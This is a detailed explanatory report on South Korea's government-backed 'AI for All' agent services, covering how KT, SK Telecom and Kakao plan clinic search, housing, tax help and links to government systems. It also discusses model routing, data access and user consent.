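KT wants to go beyond MCP, the standard Kakao also uses, and connect the agent to partners' databases, a method Lee Jin-hyung calls "Open MCP". The agent could then filter products by details a partner's ordinary search does not cover. But such a link probably takes more work for each partner and gives KT's system access to more of the partner's data. By September, five to seven more companies had asked to join, including some in finance and in hotel and restaurant booking. Lee Jin-hyung said including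 them in December would be hard and that KT would keep adding partners in February and March.

Daum is probably KT's most important partner for reaching users. Besides search, it offers email, financial information and online communities called cafes. The agent could use a person's search as context and bring in related material from those services. For example, KT planned for the closed beta to show the plot, the cast and the actors' other work when someone searched for a television drama.

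People will sign in to Ieum Cube with a Daum account at first, and in 2027 KT plans to introduce a single log-in that also covers partner services. Lee Jin-hyung spoke of using 48 million existing accounts, apparently Daum's, while 이 put the combined reach of the partners' services at more than 60 million. The larger figure exceeds the country's population, so it must count many people more than once. Many of the accounts may also be dormant, so these figures are a poor guide to how many people will use Ieum Cube.

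### Choosing an air conditioner on Danawa

KT's most detailed example takes place on Danawa, a price comparison website. A user searches for a window air conditioner and presses the Ieum button. The agent asks about conditions such as where the user will install the unit. It then looks up currently available products and compares them by price, power use and main features. The user can read the comparison and ask more questions on the same page.

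With a separate chatbot, the user would have to describe the product, note the recommended models and look up each one in a shop to check its price and terms of sale. KT wants to remove the shop lookups, as 김 reported when KT showed an example screen on 14 October. This should save the most effort for products like this one, where the buyer must weigh several conditions at once. Someone who already knows which model they want gains little, because Danawa compares prices without an agent.

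Chatbots that search the web can find prices too, so KT's advantage is smaller than its example suggests. That advantage comes mainly from access to Danawa's data, which should be more current and complete than what a chatbot finds. But an agent that works from one site's listings may miss a better offer elsewhere. It may also be less likely to suggest that a fan would be enough. Shoppers would need to know whether sellers can pay for better placement in the comparison.

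In September, Lee Jin-hyung said the process continues through to purchase, but it is unclear whether the agent would place the order or only take the shopper to the seller. The October example stopped at the comparison. It was a prepared screen, so it does not show how accurate the agent's comparisons are.

### From a travel search to a reminder

KT also wants the agent to keep working after it has found an answer. Lee Kyung-nam, who heads search at Daum, gave the example of planning a trip, as 안 (2026) reported in *여행 검색하면 숙소 예약부터 일정 알림까지"⋯KT '모두의 AI', '실행형 AI' 겨냥 [종합]*. The agent finds lodging that suits the user's tastes and dates, connects the user to a booking, adds the booking to a calendar and sends a reminder when it is time for the trip. KT is preparing a simpler version for local festivals that finds an event, adds it to the calendar and reminds the user.

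The word "connects" could mean that the agent submits the reservation itself or that it opens a booking page for the user to complete. Lee Kyung-nam said on 7 October that the group was still discussing with partners how much authority the agent should have over the final action. He acknowledged that the agent might misunderstand a request and book something the user did not want, and said the group would examine this in the beta.

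Travel bookings also appear to come later than December. *말 한마디면 알아서 척척"…KT ‘모두의 AI’ 12월 출격* (박, 2026) described them as a future step, with KT adding such functions in stages after launch. The delay in bringing in hotel-booking companies also suggests a later start. At launch, users will therefore probably have to make the reservation themselves. This also affects later steps, because the agent needs the booking site's confirmation to put the right dates in the calendar.

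### Reminders based on remembered conversations

The agent could also start tasks without being asked. A video KT showed in October featured a small-business owner who makes deliveries for a living. The agent warns the owner that a vehicle inspection is due soon, finds a nearby inspection centre, helps book a slot and adds the appointment to the calendar.

KT wants the agent to remember a user's conversations, interests and habits so that people do not have to explain their situation each time. It plans to include personalised alerts of this kind in the December version, so the alert is the step in the video most likely to be ready at launch. Booking the inspection is less certain because it needs a connection to the centre's booking system and the user's permission.

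The alert depends on a correct date. It is unclear whether the agent would take it from something the user said, a document or an official record. A date from an old conversation may be wrong if the owner has since changed vehicles. An official record would be more reliable, but KT would need access to the government system that holds it.

KT emphasises memory partly because the public-service functions may differ little between the three operators. These functions all depend on which government APIs are open, and where no API is open, KT's agent will have to send the user to Government24 or another channel. KT's plan puts personal and public functions in separate tabs. In the personal tab, for example, the agent could tell a user about new sale prices for a flat they have been following on Zigbang.

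The table divides the work in the three examples as far as KT has described it.

| Example | Steps for the agent | Steps for the user | Status for 15 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying an air conditioner | Asks about the user's conditions, finds products on sale and compares them | Presses the button, chooses a product and probably completes the purchase | The ministry announced shopping information, but the Danawa button is unconfirmed |
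| Planning a trip | Finds lodging, leads the user to a booking, adds it to the calendar and sends a reminder | Chooses the lodging and probably makes the booking | Booking is likely to come later |
| Vehicle inspection | Sends an alert, finds a centre, helps with the booking and adds it to the calendar | Probably approves the time and centre | KT plans personalised alerts for launch, but booking is unconfirmed |

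### How the Token Factory picks a model

All these functions rely on the Token Factory, KT's platform for running several AI models together, which routes each request to a suitable model. KT's router classifies a request by type of task, difficulty and field of knowledge, as 서 (2026) explained in *KT, AI 모델 자동 선택 기술 글로벌 2위…품질·비용 동시 최적화*. It then compares the quality and cost of the available models to look for one that is good enough for the task without costing more than necessary.

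Ieum Cube mainly chooses between two of Upstage's Solar models. Solar Pro 4 handles difficult reasoning, complex documents and multi-step tasks. Solar Mini 4 answers everyday questions and identifies what the user wants. It is a lighter model, with 35 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), so it is faster and cheaper to run.

Other Korean models have narrower roles. Motif's model reads very long texts, KT's own model handles work that mixes text with other media, and Saltlux supplies a model for public services. NC AI's technology produces sound and 3D content. In KT's example, a user turns a character into a 3D model and sees related products. KT plans to include this function in December. The Token Factory accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so KT expects to add or replace models without much difficulty.

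One request may pass through more than one model, though the user sees a single conversation. Suppose someone asks whether they qualify for a local scheme that helps young people with rent. According to 박, a light model first identifies what the person is asking for. A more suitable model then finds the official notice, reads the attached files and checks the conditions.

If the router misclassifies a difficult question as easy at the first stage, the user may get a fluent but poor answer without knowing that a stronger model was available. RouterArena is a public test of about 8,400 queries built by researchers at Rice University in the United States. KT's router ranked second on it in September and first by late October, according to 안 (2026), in *KT, AI 모델 500개 모은 '토큰팩토리' 공개⋯"비용 최대 25% 절감*. But a router's results depend on the models it can choose from, so the ranking is only indirect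 evidence of how well KT's router will handle Korean requests in Ieum Cube.

KT aims to use tokens at least 20% more efficiently. Cha Kyung-hoon, who leads its agent platform team, said the Token Factory saves about 16–20% of tokens. Lee Jin-hyung had earlier said that 100 graphics processors could do the work of 121. These figures roughly agree, because the same processors can handle about 19–25% more requests if each request needs 16–20% fewer tokens and the computing falls in proportion.

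Routing may account for only a small part of the saving. At KT's press conference on 27 October, Kim Jun-seok, who heads its agent research lab, said that the commercial version of the Token Factory could cut token use by up to 25%. About 20 percentage points of that come from removing unnecessary text from prompts, the material sent to a model, and the other five from routing, which means choosing the cheapest model able to do the job. This split may understate the value of routing, because it counts only tokens, and a smaller model needs less computing for each one.

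KT has also mentioned cutting input by as much as 80%, presumably a best case for long or repetitive prompts. Shortening a prompt risks removing details that matter. If the software removed a line about income limits from the rent notice, for example, the model could tell an ineligible person that they qualify. A third method keeps the text intact and runs prompt reading and answer writing on separate hardware suited to each. KT expects this to raise the number of tokens processed per minute by about 31%.

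The commercial Token Factory is a separate product that gives businesses access to more than 500 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Ieum Cube uses the same technology with Korean models, so AI for All users may not be able to choose a foreign one.

### What the television channel offers

The ministry said on 2 December that Ieum Cube would provide property and shopping information and would also be available on television. 김's report of the announcement lists no functions specific to television. It is therefore safest to expect some form of access to the service on a TV screen on 15 December, rather than the ability to book or buy things with the remote control.

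The channel could reach many homes. KT has about 9 million Genie TV set-top boxes, according to *KT, 900만 셋톱박스 데이터로 TV광고 최적화...도달률 2배* (박, 2026). It is unclear whether all of them, including older ones, will support Ieum Cube. KT also sells a newer box with an AI agent that finds programmes from a description of the plot, cast or mood and answers questions about them, according to Telecompaper's *KT launches AI-powered Genie TV Set-top Box A2*. That agent appears to be a separate product, so its functions do not show what Ieum Cube will do.

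KT presented the project in September as one agent that follows the user across the app, the web and internet television (안, 2026, *KT 컨소시엄, 모두의 AI 프로젝트 '이음' 공개*). A television's large screen suits tasks that a family does together, such as comparing holiday lodgings. Typing a long question with a remote control is awkward, so the service would work much better there with speech. Memory is harder to handle on a shared screen, because a reminder about one person's job search could appear in front of the whole family unless the agent can tell who is watching.

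## Booking a doctor, finding a home and handling taxes

Booking a doctor, finding a home and handling taxes are among the tasks mentioned most often in descriptions of AI for All. When the ministry chose the operators in August, TechSpot reported that people could use the services to make medical appointments, search for apartments and get tax guidance, and that small businesses could calculate their taxes. SK Telecom has since given the most detailed plans for clinics and taxes, and KT has done so for housing. In all three tasks, the agent mostly finds and compares information, and the user will probably still have to complete or approve any step with consequences.

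### Finding a clinic that is open tonight

SK Telecom showed a working prototype of its clinic search at the September kickoff. The agent looked for clinics with evening hours, phoned to ask how many patients were waiting and gave directions through the navigation service TMAP, according to mt.co.kr's *'AI Blueprint for All' SKT, Kakao, KT Aim to Secure 5 Million*. The search relies on Goodoc, an app for finding and booking medical care.

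Suppose a user finishes work at seven with a fever and a sore throat, and asks for a nearby clinic that is still open and not too busy. The user could type the request in SK Telecom's app or phone it in. SK Telecom planned a short special-purpose number for callers, such as 1532, according to *SK텔레콤, 1000만이 함께쓰는 ‘모두의 AI’ 만든다* (고, 2026). The agent then needs the user's location. An app can read this from the phone if the user allows it, but a caller may have to name a street or station.

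The agent also has to choose a type of clinic that suits the symptoms, a function SK Telecom said in August it was developing (박, 2026). A poor choice does little harm with a sore throat, since a general clinic and an ear, nose and throat clinic can both treat it. With chest pain, however, the agent should direct the user to emergency care instead of looking for a short queue. Another partner, Soundable Health Korea, will provide health advice that medical staff have checked, according to *SKT, '모두의 AI' 컨소시엄 출범…의료·돌봄·교육 등 8개 특화 서비스 개발* (박, 2026). SK Telecom has not said whether medical staff will also check the choice of clinic.

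Next, the agent searches Goodoc's data. Goodoc plans to supply the opening hours of clinics and pharmacies, details of doctors and specialists, and prices for treatments that national health insurance does not cover, according to 조 (2026) in *굿닥, ‘모두의AI’ SKT 컨소시엄 핵심 헬스케어 파트너사로 참여*. Its network includes about 6,000 hospitals and clinics and 3,000 pharmacies. Korea has more than 30,000 doctors' clinics, so most are outside the network. Goodoc may list their opening hours, but it probably cannot take bookings for them.

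After finding a few open clinics, the agent checks how busy they are. According to 서, SK Telecom's Kim Ji-hoon said the prototype phones the clinic because a search does not easily show the current queue. 고, who covered the same round of interviews on 14 September, described the agent checking the queue through Goodoc. Both accounts could be right if Goodoc has live queue numbers for some clinics and the agent phones the others.

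A phone call works with any clinic that answers, but information about the queue goes out of date quickly. If eight people are waiting and the doctor sees one every five minutes, the queue will clear in 40 minutes. A user who takes 20 minutes to get there would wait another 20, plus five for each person who walks in during the journey, because the user has no place in the queue until they arrive. Joining the queue from the office would help this user more than knowing how long it is.

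### Who makes the appointment

Goodoc's app already offers both appointments at a set time and early check-in, which puts patients on a clinic's waiting list before they arrive. News reports often call both "booking". At seven in the evening, our user needs early check-in.

The reported demonstration went straight from the phone call to directions, with no check-in or appointment. SK Telecom plans to add booking, but reports differ on how it would work. 고 described the agent making the booking through Goodoc. In August, 박 wrote that the agent would find a clinic and "connect" the user to a booking, which could mean it submits the booking or only opens Goodoc. 조 reported that Goodoc would link its check-in, appointment and remote consultation services to AI for All, and that the partners would settle the details later.

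Goodoc's system will therefore probably record the booking, but SK Telecom has not made clear whether the user or the agent will submit it. If the agent passes the user to Goodoc, the user may have to log in, enter the patient's details and confirm. If the agent submits the booking, the user only has to check and approve it, as SK Telecom has promised for everything the agent does. Passing the user to Goodoc is easier to build and makes mistaken bookings less likely, but it would not help someone who phoned the agent to avoid using an app.

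Once the user has chosen a clinic, TMAP supplies the route. This is the simplest step because the agent only has to pass on the clinic's address. The user still has to travel there, show identification, describe the symptoms to the doctor and pay. If the user feels better and stays at home, somebody has to cancel the booking to avoid wasting the clinic's time. SK Telecom has not described how the agent would handle cancellations.

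Some of this will probably not work on 15 December. 박 wrote on 2 December that SK Telecom's medical functions were still in preparation, and the company has not confirmed that the agent will make calls at launch. Clinic search is the most likely to be ready because it needs neither a phone call nor access to a booking system.

SK Telecom also plans for its agent to help users after a doctor's visit. The agent would gather a user's check-up results and prescriptions, explain them in plain language and track tests the user needs to repeat. This could help people whose records are spread across several clinics, but it requires far more sensitive data than a search for opening hours does.

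### What Kakao's medical agent adds

Kim Se-woong said at the September kickoff that Kakao plans to connect specialist agents for medical care, jobs, finance and "life care" to its service, ZDNet Korea reported. He did not say whether the medical agent would answer health questions, find a clinic, make a booking or do all of these, so there is little basis yet for comparing it with SK Telecom's prototype.

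Seoul National University Hospital is part of Kakao's group and could help make health answers more reliable. But it is a large hospital that takes patients by referral, so it is of little use to someone looking for a local clinic at seven in the evening. For that, Kakao would need a partner with data on ordinary clinics.

In December 2025, ZDNet Korea reported that people would be able to check in and make appointments with Goodoc through KakaoTalk's booking feature, which is separate from AI for All. If Kakao connects its agent, TokTok Baksa, to that feature, the agent could offer clinic bookings without a phone call. Kakao has not announced such a connection. An agent that only sends users to a booking page would save them little compared with using the existing feature directly.

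KT has said the least about medical care. *KT, 6000만 생활 접점에 '모두의 AI' 심는다* (박, 2026) lists partners in search, shopping, property, education and finance, but no clinic-booking company.

### Searching for an apartment with Zigbang data

KT's housing search uses data from Zigbang, an app that lists homes for sale and rent. At a KT event on 7 October, the group gave the example of a user looking for an apartment that fits their budget and commute. The agent finds suitable areas and apartment complexes, then shows nearby amenities, past sale prices and current market prices, 박 reported.

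For example, a user might have 600 million won and want to live within 40 minutes of the office. The agent first has to list the areas within that travel time. It can then use Zigbang's data to rule out complexes that are too expensive and look for homes for sale in the rest. KT has not named the source of its travel times, which matters because a journey can take much longer at eight in the morning than at noon.

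Data on whole complexes is especially useful in Korea, where one complex often contains hundreds of similar flats, so a recent sale is a good guide to what another flat of the same size there should cost. The agent needs to make clear whether it is showing a listing price, which is what the seller wants, or a recorded sale price, which is what a buyer agreed to pay. Buyers and sellers have up to 30 days to report a sale, so recorded prices can lag when the market moves quickly. If the latest recorded sale was at 580 million won and the cheapest listing is at 640 million, the complex may no longer fit the user's budget.

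For the closed beta, KT planned to answer property questions with Zigbang's data on complexes and prices, according to 안. For the full service, KT also wants the agent to find and compare homes on the market based on a user's interests and earlier conversations, 서 reported. The agent would also alert users to new listings and sale prices for apartments they follow, according to 이.

Housing search is one of the functions more likely to be available on 15 December. The ministry has announced that Ieum Cube will provide property information, and 박's December article described recommendations that match a user's budget and commute. Property alerts are a little less certain, because KT plans personalised alerts for launch but has not confirmed that they will cover property.

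### What happens after the search

KT's housing examples end when the user has found a home. The user still has to contact a real estate broker, arrange and attend a viewing, check the property register for mortgages, negotiate the price and sign the contract.

These remaining steps carry most of the financial risk. Under Korea's *jeonse* system, for instance, a tenant pays the landlord a large deposit instead of monthly rent and gets it back at the end of the lease. The deposit can be hundreds of millions of won, and the tenant may lose part of it if the landlord has borrowed too much against the home. An agent that compares prices well could still recommend a flat where the deposit is at risk. KT has not announced a check on the landlord's debts, so a recommendation from Ieum Cube is not evidence that the deposit is safe.

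Applying for public housing is a separate task, which KT has not included in its examples. Applicants must meet rules on income, assets and household, and they apply when a public housing body advertises homes. In KT's rent-subsidy example, the agent would check the conditions and then list the steps and documents, but the user would complete the application.

KT's service will begin by providing the form and explaining how to fill it in. Daum's Lee Kyung-nam explained at the October event that returning a completed form would be more convenient, but that handling the personal data could lead to a leak. In the closed beta, KT planned to end answers about government support with a link to Government24 or another relevant page.

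SK Telecom's plan covers more of the application process. Its partner Persona AI is responsible for explaining housing support and how to register a new address. The agent would show its source and the date the information applied, then lead the user to the application after an identity check. Conditions can change from year to year, so the date would help users avoid relying on an old notice. "Housing support" could include public rental homes as well as rent subsidies, but SK Telecom has not listed the schemes. It has not announced a property search like KT's.

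Kakao has not described a housing function in any detail. Its planned search for welfare benefits could help people find rent support, but it would not help them choose a flat.

### How far the tax help goes

Promises of tax help are harder to interpret because they can cover very different amounts of work. Suppose a freelance designer earned 30 million won last year, and clients withheld 3.3% of each payment, or 990,000 won in total, as advance tax.

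An agent could explain to the designer when to file a return and what usually counts as a business expense. To calculate the tax, it would need the designer's income, expenses and deductions. It could then compare the result with the 990,000 won already paid and estimate a refund or a further bill. To prepare a return, the agent would have to enter every figure in the right place and decide how to treat doubtful expenses. Filing means submitting the return to the National Tax Service, usually through its website, Hometax.

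Mistakes become more serious as the agent does more. The designer can check an explanation against the official guidance, and may notice an estimate that looks too good. But once a wrong return is filed, the designer may have to correct it and pay a penalty, even if the agent chose the figures.

The promise TechSpot reported for individuals was only guidance. Small businesses should get more from SK Telecom, whose agent would organise their sales, costs and taxes in one place and find government support they could apply for. In 고's article, small-business owners would use the app to look up and manage tax and sales information. This is much more limited than the article's opening claim that people would be able to pay taxes with a few spoken words.

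SK Telecom's group includes a computing company owned by the Korean tax accountants' association. That company and two other partners, Alfred and Channel Corporation, will support small businesses with automated customer service, tax and financial processing, and referrals to tax accountants. "Processing" could mean anything from sorting receipts to preparing a return. The referrals suggest that accountants will still handle at least the difficult cases. In September, SK Telecom was still considering whether AI might carry out tax work for small businesses.

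Kim Ji-hoon's comments also suggest that the service is unlikely to file taxes at launch. He said that in tax, finance and medicine, it should not make important decisions or carry them out based on an AI answer alone. SK Telecom plans to start with lower-risk services and expand gradually.

No operator appears to have announced a connection to Hometax, which holds records such as electronic invoices and past returns. Without one, SK Telecom's agent would have to base its tax overview on figures from the business owner, accounting software or card companies. An overview based only on card sales would leave out sales paid for by bank transfer. The owner would also have to file through Hometax or an accountant.

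In KT's example for small businesses, which does not include tax, a shop owner asks why sales have fallen, and the agent suggests possible reasons from market and consumer data. It then looks for support schemes, checks whether the owner qualifies and explains the documents and procedure.

Kakao's trademark application covers tax consultations and information about filing taxes, ZDNet Korea reported. The Korean wording for the filing information is narrower than Nam's English description, "tax filing assistance", which sounds more like help with completing a return. Kakao said it applied early because it was preparing various AI services, and it has not announced a tax function for TokTok Baksa.

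### Who may file a return for someone else

Taxpayers in Korea can file their own returns, but the Certified Tax Accountant Act generally allows only registered tax accountants and other legally authorized professionals, such as lawyers, to file for them. The restriction also covers preparing tax documents and giving tax advice.

An AI service therefore faces less legal risk when it gives general information or helps users complete returns that they submit themselves. The law is less clear if the agent decides which expenses to claim and files the return after one tap from the user. The user has approved the return, but the agent has done most of what an accountant would do. Personal advice could also raise a legal question, even if the agent files nothing. SK Telecom's referrals to tax accountants avoid the problem, provided the accountants actually do the work reserved for them.

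Private tax apps have already tested these limits. The tax accountants' association accused the company behind Samjjeomsam, a popular refund app, of doing tax work without a licence, but prosecutors declined to charge it in 2023. That outcome makes it easier to defend software that helps people file for themselves, but it does not settle how the law would apply to an agent that makes more of the decisions.

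Consumer bodies received 281 enquiries about tax-filing services in September 2026, up from 130 in August and 34 a year earlier, according to *직접 신고했는데 수수료 내라?* (김, 2026). One person checked a possible refund in an app and then filed directly with the tax service, but the company behind the app still demanded a fee, as if it had obtained the refund. These enquiries are not proven cases of wrongdoing, but they show how easily people can lose track of what a tax service has done for them. A free estimate from an AI for All agent could help, as long as the user knows who will file the return and whether a referral to an accountant costs money.

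The table gives the position for each operator on 6 December 2026.

| Task | SK Telecom | KT | Kakao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a doctor | The September prototype found a clinic, asked about the queue and gave directions. Booking through Goodoc is in preparation, with no confirmed date. | KT has named no clinic-booking partner. | Kakao announced a medical agent in September but gave no details of what it would do. |
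| Finding a home | SK Telecom announced help with housing support, including a link to the application. It has not announced a property search. | Property information from Zigbang is due at launch. KT plans guidance on rent support, but has not announced help with viewings, contracts or public housing applications. | Kakao's benefits search may find rent support. It has not announced a property search. |
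| Handling taxes | SK Telecom announced a tax overview for small businesses and referrals to accountants. It has not confirmed either for launch or announced that the agent will file returns. | KT described help with finding business support, but no tax function. | The trademark application covers tax consultations and filing information. Kakao has not announced a tax function. |

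## Connections to government services

Much of the help with rent support and taxes stops when a government office takes over. The programme requires each operator to provide a public-service agent that is meant to go further, by finding benefits that suit a citizen's circumstances and completing the paperwork.

Financial News commissioned a survey of 1,000 people aged 20 to 59, in which 38.6% wanted AI for All to explain government support and public services and help them apply. This was the second most popular function, well behind searching for information and answering questions, at 68.5%. The survey excluded people aged 60 and over, who may need this help most.

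### How an agent finds a benefit

Suppose a 27-year-old has just moved to Suwon and is struggling with the rent. The agent needs the public rules of each support scheme, such as limits on age, income and assets. It also needs facts about this person, which have to come from the user or from government records.

Asking users about their income is simpler than checking government records, but people often don't know the figure an office will use, especially if it counts the whole household. The agent can then say only that the person may qualify. Government records would give a firmer answer, but they are sensitive, and the operator needs a legal basis to use them.

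Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told the cabinet on 1 December that the service would detect users' locations and offer relevant services (AsiaOne, *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says*, 2026). This should work well for finding a nearby public office. It is less reliable for local benefits, which often depend on a person's registered address. Someone registered in Suwon who uses the service at work in Seoul could be offered Seoul's schemes instead of Suwon's.

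Telling people about benefits before they ask is even harder. The agent can track new schemes because the government announces them publicly, but without access to records it can detect a birth or job loss only if the user mentions it.

The Interior Ministry, which runs Government24, already has a service for this called the Benefits Notifier. The ministry planned to expand it to about 7,500 kinds of benefit by 2026, according to Digital Today. If an agent wrongly suggested just 1% of them, the user would get about 75 useless recommendations. Operators would therefore gain a lot from using the Notifier's results instead of building their own search, but it is unclear whether they will be able to.

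### The AI National Secretary pilot

The closest forerunner of the public-service agent is the AI National Secretary, which some English-language reports call the AI National Assistant or Citizen Secretary. The Interior Ministry signed agreements with Naver and Kakao in October 2025 and began the pilot on 9 March 2026. Users can get about 100 kinds of electronic certificate, including a copy of their resident registration, according to asiae.co.kr's *Just Say "Issue My Certificate" on Naver or Kakao App* (2026). They can also find and reserve more than 1,200 public sports facilities, meeting rooms and other spaces through Share Nuri, a government booking service.

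Naver users open the AI National Secretary from the app's "My" menu. KakaoTalk users add a channel named after Goopy, the service's character. When someone asks for a certificate, Naver's or Kakao's own language model, which the company has adapted for public services, identifies the document they want. The user proves their identity once. The request must then reach the government system that holds the record, and the certificate comes back electronically.

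Little is public about what happens between the app and the government system. It is unclear whether the company's servers ever hold a readable copy of the certificate, which would show the user's address and possibly their family members.

The ministry consulted closely with the National Intelligence Service, Korea's spy agency, which also helps protect government networks. asiae.co.kr reported that they strengthened security for AI agents and other key technologies, but did not specify the measures. The consultation is a good sign for the pilot, but it is weak evidence about the safety of AI for All, because that program involves more companies and different models.

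### How AI for All builds on the pilot

In July, the government planned for AI for All to work with the National Secretary. Kim and Han reported that users would be able to obtain certificates and reserve public facilities from the chat window, get scholarship recommendations, and find and apply for welfare benefits. The pilot already offers certificates and facility reservations, but not scholarship recommendations or welfare applications.

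The Interior Ministry also plans an intermediary platform to let more private AI companies take part. That could matter most to SK Telecom and KT, which were not partners in the pilot. Kakao has a head start because it has already connected its own model to these services, although it is unclear how much of that work TokTok Baksa can reuse. Naver has the same experience but is not part of AI for All.

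The Interior Ministry is improving its own website. AI Government24 lets people describe what they need in everyday language, then explains the procedure and required documents and links to the application page. Its pilot also began on 9 March and recorded 28.48 million cumulative users in about three months, according to *“등본 줘” 말 한마디면 끝…대화만으로 민원 해결하는 'AI 에이전트' 도입* (최, 2026). The figure probably counts repeat visits, since it exceeds half the population.

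The ministry plans to let people obtain documents through conversation alone, in phases from the end of 2026, according to *말로 민원 신청하고 서류 발급까지…행안부, 'AI정부24' 연말 고도화* (한, 2026). People may soon be able to ask AI Government24, the AI National Secretary or an AI for All agent for a copy of their resident registration.

The government plans to reduce some of this overlap from 2027 by linking Government24, the National Secretary and the Benefits Notifier to offer one personalised AI National Secretary, as 박 (2026) reported in *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담…2027년 ‘AI국민비서’ 도입*. The new service could compete with AI for All or become the system its agents rely on.

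The second outcome seems more likely. Kim Hyung-cheol heads the National Information Society Agency, which supports the government's digital projects. In an August interview with 장 (2026, *'NIA 수장' 김형철 "AI 정부 하나로 연결…'OO24' 찾아다니는 시대 끝낼 것*), he described the AI National Secretary as a way to use public services through familiar private apps. Bae also told the cabinet that the government's own AI services would gradually join AI for All (송, 2026, *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'*).

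### Reading, linking and acting

An agent can connect to government services at three levels. The simplest is reading public data. If someone asks which documents they need to register a new address, the agent can look up the official guidance and explain it without identifying the user. The main risk is that the agent may rely on an outdated notice.

At the next level, the agent sends the user to the right page. 안 reported that KT planned to start this way in its closed beta. The user would still have to log in, complete the form and submit it. A link that opens the exact application is far more useful than one that opens the Government24 home page.

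The deepest level is acting on a government system for the user, as the AI National Secretary does when it fetches a certificate. Submitting an application is also at this level but is harder. Fetching a certificate leaves the official record unchanged, and the agent needs little more than the user's identity and the type of document. An application for rent support may need income figures, a lease and bank details, and an official then has to decide on it. An agent that can fetch many kinds of certificates may therefore still be unable to apply for benefits.

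The table shows the deepest connection that each operator has described.

| Operator | Position for 15 December | Plans for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | Explanations and links are likely. Fetching 83 kinds of certificate through Government24 is in development but unconfirmed for launch. | More direct connections are likely if the government opens its APIs, but SK Telecom has given no timetable. |
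| KT | The agent explains a scheme, links to the right page and gives guidance on the form. | KT has given no date for submitting applications. |
| Kakao | The ministry announced that users will be able to submit applications, but did not name them. | Kakao wants the agent to apply for a benefit and keep helping until the person receives it, but has given no date. |

As described, Kakao has the deepest connection at launch, though "submit applications" could mean either that the agent sends a completed form to a government office or that it opens a page where the user does so. SK Telecom's plan is more specific, but in mid-November Financial News reported that the company was still pursuing a link to Government24.

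KT's planned single log-in would not by itself let the agent use someone's Government24 account, because it covers KT's partner companies.

Bae's recent statements don't make clear what the chatbot will do at launch. He told the cabinet that it would help with taxes and government certificates, which could mean explaining how to get a certificate or actually getting it for the user. For taxes, it is more likely to explain the process, since no operator appears to have announced a link to Hometax. The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026) reported that he also promised agent functions that connect with government systems. But he said that the service would be developed in stages and might not be complete until the end of 2027.

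### What slows deeper connections

One obstacle is that the science ministry runs AI for All but does not control most of the systems its agents need. The Interior Ministry runs Government24, and other ministries, local governments and public bodies hold many of the records. Lee Hae-min, the president's senior secretary for AI, said in October that barriers between ministries slow even good policies, as 박 (2026) reported in *이해민 AI수석 “부처 간 칸막이 없애야”…CAIO협의회 첫 주재*.

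Even when agencies agree to share data, it may not be compatible. Kim Hyung-cheol told 장 that agencies use different formats, terms and retrieval methods, so an AI system may be unable to interpret or combine data that is already public. For example, one office might define a household as everyone registered at an address, while another counts only close family. An agent that combined their figures without accounting for the difference could misjudge a person's eligibility.

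Kim wants agencies to describe their data in a standard way, with a summary of each dataset, so that an agent can find the relevant data without reading everything. Agencies would provide the data through MCP, the standard Kakao uses for outside tools, and a central gateway would direct each request to the right source. Kim said the gap between this goal and the current situation worried him most.

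Even with technical access, an operator needs legal permission to use a record. Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies to tell people when they are using AI and to manage the risks of high-impact systems. But whether an agent may use administrative information depends on other laws, which set conditions according to the type of data and its purpose. Financial News reported that public bodies do not think they can give private AI companies blanket access to administrative or personal information. An industry source told the paper that the government had no common standard for how much access the agents may have to public data and systems, and that this was probably making development harder.

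A common standard would save the operators from negotiating separately with every agency. Different types of records would still need different handling, since a person's welfare history carries very different risks from a list of swimming pools.

Older systems add to the work because a website designed for people may have no API for submitting forms. An agent could try to fill in the web page as a person would, but it might fail whenever the agency changed the layout. Lim Moon-young, vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, said that Korea had built up significant technological debt and needed to replace outdated systems as well as revise its laws, Digital Today reported.

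Security checks also take time, and the government has reason to be careful. President Lee Jae Myung told the cabinet on 1 December that Korea was developing public AI partly to prevent leaks of national data, and cited a breach involving Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. A leak through one of the three operators would defeat that purpose. The Interior Ministry also plans ethical standards and impact assessments for public-sector AI. These could catch problems early, but they may add another step before an agency connects its system.

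### What the ministries have agreed to open

*이재명 정부 2년차, “손에 잡히는 성과” 속도전…연말까지 47개 중앙기관에 '온-AI' 도입* (안, 2026) reports that the government said in July it would open 100 key public datasets by the end of the year. This is the clearest commitment, and it predates the choice of operators. The data should help agents answer questions, but public datasets normally leave out personal records, so it will not let an agent fetch a certificate or submit an application.

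AI Government24 may help more with those tasks. The Interior Ministry is linking services from 325 organisations for it and working to open APIs and standardised data that language models can use. The ministry has not confirmed that it will give the operators the same access, but if it does, they could reach many agencies through one connection.

Talks specifically about AI for All began around the end of August. 박 (2026), in *SKT·카카오·KT, '모두의 AI' 개발 시동…1000만 MAU 목표*, reported that discussions with ministries about opening public data would run alongside development of the services. On 2 October, AI officers from 42 central agencies met to discuss, among other things, launch preparations and a government-wide data pipeline. The Interior Ministry asked the other agencies to cooperate on the pipeline. The meeting had previously covered 28 agencies, so the expansion brought in more of those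 that hold useful data.

No ministry appears to have published a list of the systems that the operators may use or the applications that their agents may submit. According to Financial News, the government intended to use the closed beta's results to set its data access policy before the launch. The beta was still running on 1 December, which left two weeks for the government to settle the policy and for the operators to adapt their services. The agents will therefore probably start with explanations and links for most public services, and direct connections will follow as each agency opens its systems.

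## Log-in, consent and other safeguards on delegated actions

An agent connected to a booking site or a public office still needs the user's authority to act there. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a room in Gangneung for two nights, for no more than 240,000 won in total. The agent has to identify the user, use their account at a booking site, pass on some personal details, and get approval for the room and the payment. Afterwards, the user needs a record of what the agent did and a way to cancel.

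The operators are still working out many of these safeguards. The National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA) is a government body that supports the programme. Its head, Park Yun-kyu, admitted on 26 November that the original plan had not given much weight to problems with agents, according to *'모두의 AI'도 에이전트 부작용 대비…NIPA "안전조치 강화* (이, 2026). NIPA was then still discussing privacy, security and guardrails (limits that stop an AI system from doing harm) with the operators.

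### Log-in and proof of identity

KT will initially use the Daum log-in, which shows that the user knows a password or holds a registered phone. That lets the agent find the right conversations and reminders, and is probably enough for a hotel booking. It does not prove the user's legal name, and a public office needs that proof before issuing a certificate.

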